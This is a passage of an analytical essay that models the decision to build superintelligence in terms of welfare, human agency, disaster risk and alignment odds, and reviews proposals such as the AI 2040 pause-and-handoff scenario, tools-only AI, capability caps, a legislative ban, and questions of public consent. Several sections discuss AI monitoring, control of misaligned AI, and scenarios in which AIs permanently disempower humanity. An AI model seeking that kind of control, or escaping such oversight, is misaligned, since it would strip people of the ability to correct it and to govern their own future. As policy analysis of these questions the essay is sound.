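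If *A* is at least as large as *W*, even guaranteed alignment would not justify building the AI, because the aligned future would be no better than the present. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) seems to hold this view about a future in which governments no longer need people's cooperation. He thinks "no amount" of progress or growth would make up for the lost autonomy.

Many critics of AI development think *p* is far too low for *A* to make a difference. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Some heads of AI companies also give estimates that, by the figures in the table, would rule out building such an AI. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher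 Émile Torres reports that Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent and that Musk puts the chance of everyone dying at 20 percent.

For someone who thinks failure would be less bad, how much they value agency could determine whether they should build the AI. If *D* is 200 rather than 900, the chance of alignment needed to justify building is 67 percent for a welfarist and 77 percent for a pluralist who sets *A* at 40. If the actual chance is 75 percent, the welfarist should build and the pluralist should not.

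### What the calculation leaves out

A world without superintelligence also has risks, such as nuclear war and diseases that people might never learn to cure. If people would lose *N* on average by not building, the bar becomes (*D* − *N*)/(*D* + *W* − *A*). With *D* at 900 again and *N* at 50, it falls to 85 percent for the welfarist and 89 percent for the pluralist. Building could be right even when *A* exceeds *W*. If *A* is 120, an aligned AI leaves people 20 units worse off than they are now, but without it they would lose 50 on average. In that case, they should build if they are more than about 97 percent sure of alignment.

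The calculation also leaves out the option of building the AI later. Suppose *p* is 60 percent today and would be 95 percent after twenty years of research. For the pluralist, building now is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 900 = −324, while building later is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 900 = 12. The benefits people missed in those twenty years would have to be enormous for building now to be better.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. An 85-year-old woman with cancer may have one year to live without the AI and 31 years if it is built and aligned. If she counts only her own years, she should want it built as long as *p* is above 1/31, or about 3 percent. Her great-grandson, who expects to live another 80 years without the AI and 110 with an aligned one, should want *p* to be at least about 73 percent before it is built.

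Finally, *A* depends on how designers build the AI. If people could overrule and dismiss it, *W* might fall from 100 to 90 and *A* from 40 to 5. The pluralist's bar would then drop from 93.75 percent to 91.4 percent. People might also stop a misaligned AI before it did the most harm, which would lower *D*. But they could misuse the same power over a good AI.

Growiec's claim that humanity would refuse to give up control implies that a truly aligned AI would never take away agency that people wanted to keep. On this view, any unwanted loss of control counts as a failure of alignment, so *A* is zero. But if Yudkowsky is right that greater minds would overshadow people even without interfering with them, some loss remains however carefully the AI holds back.

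### Slowing down before a handover

The most detailed plan for building superintelligence slowly is *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

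In the scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AIs outperform top human experts and work faster and more cheaply. Separately trained AIs watch one another for signs of misalignment, and teams of testers keep attacking the safeguards. The economy grows so fast that governments agree to limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend pays everyone a share of the proceeds. Rodriguez and Cox of the 80,000 Hours Podcast summarise Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, as saying that people would use the slower decade to solve alignment, spread the benefits, and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

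The plan treats human control as much more important while people are deciding what to build than afterwards. Its alignment roadmap ends with a phase called "handoff", and one of the forecasters has said that by the time of the epilogue, people should mostly be leaving the remaining problems to AIs. In that epilogue, each person receives a tradable claim to a share of space, and rules forbid slavery and torture everywhere. People therefore keep considerable individual agency through property, but humanity no longer decides its future collectively.

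Readers of the scenario have disagreed about whether even individual agency would last. One argued that agreements to live and let live have worked better than wars of religion, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, or even a few hundred. Another replied that religious believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and that others might do the same to prove their own loyalty. The rule against slavery does not settle whether parents may use an AI to permanently set their descendants' beliefs.

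In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander admires the scenario because it describes a success that people could be proud to tell their children about. This is partly a point about agency, since the generation that negotiated the delay would have done something difficult and important, while later generations would have no comparable role.

### Building only tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, opposes building superintelligence on the current path. He would also prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would still let companies make powerful tools that lack at least one of those qualities, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

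*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives his reasons. Rivals would see an AI company or country that seemed about to win the race to AGI as a threat to their survival, and they might attack to stop it. If everyone kept control of their AIs, several hostile powers would each have extremely dangerous ones. Aguirre concludes that the race will end in a catastrophic conflict or with AI in charge unless the parties agree to stop or someone makes them.

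He thinks people would lose control even if every AI was helpful. For example, a chief executive whose competitors use AGI has to use it too. Its advice is good again and again, but she cannot follow how it gets its results. Eventually she does little more than click "yes, go ahead".

Most of the harms Aguirre lists, such as mass surveillance and war, would also matter to a welfarist. But he grants that a world full of powerful, independent AIs might be good for humans, and still objects that "it wouldn't be our world". A welfarist has no reason to mind that, so Aguirre seems here to value human control for its own sake.

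People would still be needed if they had only tools. A ship without an AI that could fly it would need its navigator, and no one would wonder whether her job was a charade. The option of using tools also makes superintelligence harder to justify. Suppose tools alone would bring welfare worth 50 with no loss of agency and little danger. A superintelligence would then have to be worth more than 50 on average. With *D* at 900, this would raise the welfarist's bar from 90 to 95 percent and the pluralist's to almost 99 percent. A welfarist who believed tools could do half the good should therefore be more cautious than a pluralist who thought the only alternative to superintelligence was to gain nothing.

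Aguirre's example of the chief executive also shows where the line between tools and AGI is weakest. An AI adviser with no power to act could end up making most of her decisions if its advice was good enough and she always took it.

### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* holds that AI should maximise human empowerment, and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

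Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and before passing each threshold they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman gave no number for it and did not say who would check on the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

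Downes is right that a limit might keep moving forever if it moves whenever a company has good enough safeguards. But it would still be a real limit if someone independent could refuse to move it.

The proposal's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is useful for comparing models but is a poor measure of how far any of them exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small language models, which were clearly not superintelligent.

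Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this sets *A* at least as high as *W*. Their rule for moving the limit suggests that they value control more as a means to safety, because better monitoring makes a very capable AI safer but does not give people more to do. Letting the limit rise with human abilities is closer to Yudkowsky's hope that people will grow into Minds themselves.

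Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found that limits on how smart a model may be were already a main topic in early October at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. A fixed cap would suit someone who thinks it is bad in itself for AI to become far smarter than people. But it would give up whatever good only a smarter AI could do, and would need enforcement for as long as anyone could build one.

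### Not building it

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to make superintelligence illegal. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

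Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, and those Cappelletti quotes worry about disaster. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people should not be playing such games. His argument is about *p* and *D*, and a welfarist can accept it.

The bill goes further than that argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the target as machines that humans cannot control. But the bill's definition also covers any AI that matches people's cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, whether or not humans can control it, and the ban is permanent. Someone who cared only about safety would want the ban to end once there was good enough evidence of alignment. Geoffrey Hinton,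 Yoshua Bengio and others have called for such a temporary ban, lasting until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it (quoted in an earlier draft bill on data centres, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

A permanent ban makes sense for people who think *A* is at least as large as *W*. It can also make sense for people who care only about welfare but doubt anyone could ever show that *p* is high enough, or who expect companies to exploit any exception.

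### Is any other plan stable?

Mowshowitz supports not building superintelligence because he thinks the alternatives lead to people handing control to AI, or to something worse. As far as he can tell, every plan he has seen for keeping people in charge of such systems either involves something worse than that or is too unstable to last. He says it would be really good if someone came up with a better plan.

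The instability comes from competition, as in Aguirre's example of the chief executive. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who observes that organisations that bet on AI have done so well that others end up giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. Teslo says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

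Barak hopes that AI monitoring can keep people in control, but this depends on aligned AIs staying far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but points out that even this plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

A stronger reply is that a ban would be unstable for the same reason. Each country would gain by secretly breaking it, and doing so would cost less as chips became cheaper. AI 2040 also describes a variant called Plan S, which freezes AI capabilities but lets chip factories grow slowly. One critic warned that if chip research also continued, superintelligence might arrive much faster once the freeze ended. A lasting ban would probably have to restrict chips too. If governments could enforce such a ban, they might also be able to enforce a rule that people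 must approve certain decisions.

Mowshowitz could answer that a ban is easier to check. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they would find it hard to tell whether a minister was making decisions or just approving the AI's recommendations. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a ban for now, though someone could still find a better test.

People could also give an AI one lasting power, the power to stop anyone from giving AIs more. Mowshowitz might call this a handover too. But people would still make nearly all their own decisions, so even a pluralist who would never accept rule by an AI might accept this, especially if people could take the power back.

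### Disempowerment in good outcomes

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI risk, thinks humanity will probably survive if companies reach AGI soon on their current path, but that it will never regain power. He assumes the AIs will care about people at least slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Factory farms make animals suffer because farmers profit from them, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to treat them badly. It could also keep them alive and happy using a tiny fraction of what it owned. So he thinks even slight concern would be enough for the AIs to give people very good lives within whatever share of the universe they allowed them, but not enough for the AIs to give them an equal share or a say in how the universe is divided.

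Nesov gives rough probabilities of 20 percent for extinction, 1 percent for outcomes that badly warp humanity's future, and 2 percent for humanity getting a significant part of the universe. That leaves about 77 percent for permanent disempowerment. If these estimates are right, *A* is part of nearly every future in which people survive.

Whether such a future is bad depends on the views that divide welfarists and pluralists. Nesov himself does not think a superintelligence running the world would make people's choices any less their own. He compares its rule to the laws of physics, which do not coerce anyone. People could still choose their work and govern their towns. A defender of self-government would object that humanity could never change the terms under which it lived.

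On his figures, extinction also matters much more to the decision than agency does. Suppose that *W* is 100 in every future where people survive, *D* is 900 and *A* is 40. The 21 percent chance of a disaster then subtracts 189 from the total, while the 77 percent chance of disempowerment subtracts only 31. Building comes out worse than not building even if *A* is zero.

The premise that AIs would care slightly about humanity is open to doubt. A reader of Nesov's argument compared asking AIs to leave the Earth a sliver of sunlight to asking a billionaire for a few dollars, which most people who ask don't get. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a far more noticeable cause than any one person. He accepts that this helps only if the AIs care about humanity at all.

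A permanent ban on superintelligence would have its own drawbacks, according to a 2022 essay by Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger. They argue that humanity needs superintelligence to reach the best possible futures, because many problems are too complex for minds that can hold fewer than ten things in working memory. They also expect that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually meet aliens who had it. They give rough odds of four to one that the aliens, or an AI the aliens had built, would then take control of the future. A ban meant to keep humans in control might therefore fail to do so.

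This is a reason not to give up on superintelligence for ever, but it is a very weak reason against waiting a century. Soares and Bensinger rank a future with unaided humans far above one with misaligned AI, and they don't think that needing superintelligence means letting it do everything. Their argument is therefore compatible with a long pause, and with building an AI that leaves most decisions to people.

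### Who may decide for everyone

A company that builds a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who have never used its products. Torres calls this tyranny, because the companies promise democracy once superintelligence arrives but have never asked the public whether they should build it. Torres recalls that in 2016 Altman said OpenAI was planning a way to let much of the world elect representatives to a governing board, but it never did.

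Societies would have few new inventions if each needed everyone's permission, and nobody voted on the printing press. But people could regulate printing later, and it did not threaten to kill them all. Most people accept that a man may take a large risk with his own life, but not with his neighbours' lives, even if he expects them to thank him afterwards.

Some people defend building such an AI without permission by arguing that somebody worse will build it otherwise. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate everyone else. Both plans rest on the thought that "we are the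 good guys", and Buterin is right that nearly every competitor can say this. The argument can still be correct for one of them, but outsiders have no good way to know which, and being correct would not give that company authority over people who disagree.

It is hard to say what would count as consent. If everyone had to agree, one person's refusal could stop the project. Using a chatbot does not mean consenting to a superintelligence, just as buying a car does not mean consenting to a motorway through one's house. Predicting that people would be glad afterwards establishes only hypothetical consent, which does not give them the final decision.

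A treaty between governments is more realistic than a worldwide referendum, but it could represent far fewer people. In the AI 2040 scenario, the two governments that make the decisive agreement rule only about a fifth of the world's population, and one of them does not hold competitive national elections. A referendum would include far more people, but a bare majority still seems too little for an irreversible decision, and many countries require more than that to amend their constitutions. Children and people not yet born could not vote, although they would live with the result longest.

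People who are dying of diseases that an AI might cure have not consented to a ban either. This is a serious complaint, because a ban actively stops others from trying to help them. But later voters could lift a ban, whereas nobody would be left to reverse the decision to build a superintelligence if it failed.

Voters could give better consent if they decided in stages, each time granting limited authority that would lapse unless they renewed it. They would also need to know what the companies were doing. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have already automated. Without this information, people might vote on a handover that had largely taken place.

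For someone who values self-government for its own sake, even an informed vote to hand over power permanently would not make *A* zero. People would have used their authority to give it up, which is better than having a company take it, but their descendants would have just as little say either way.
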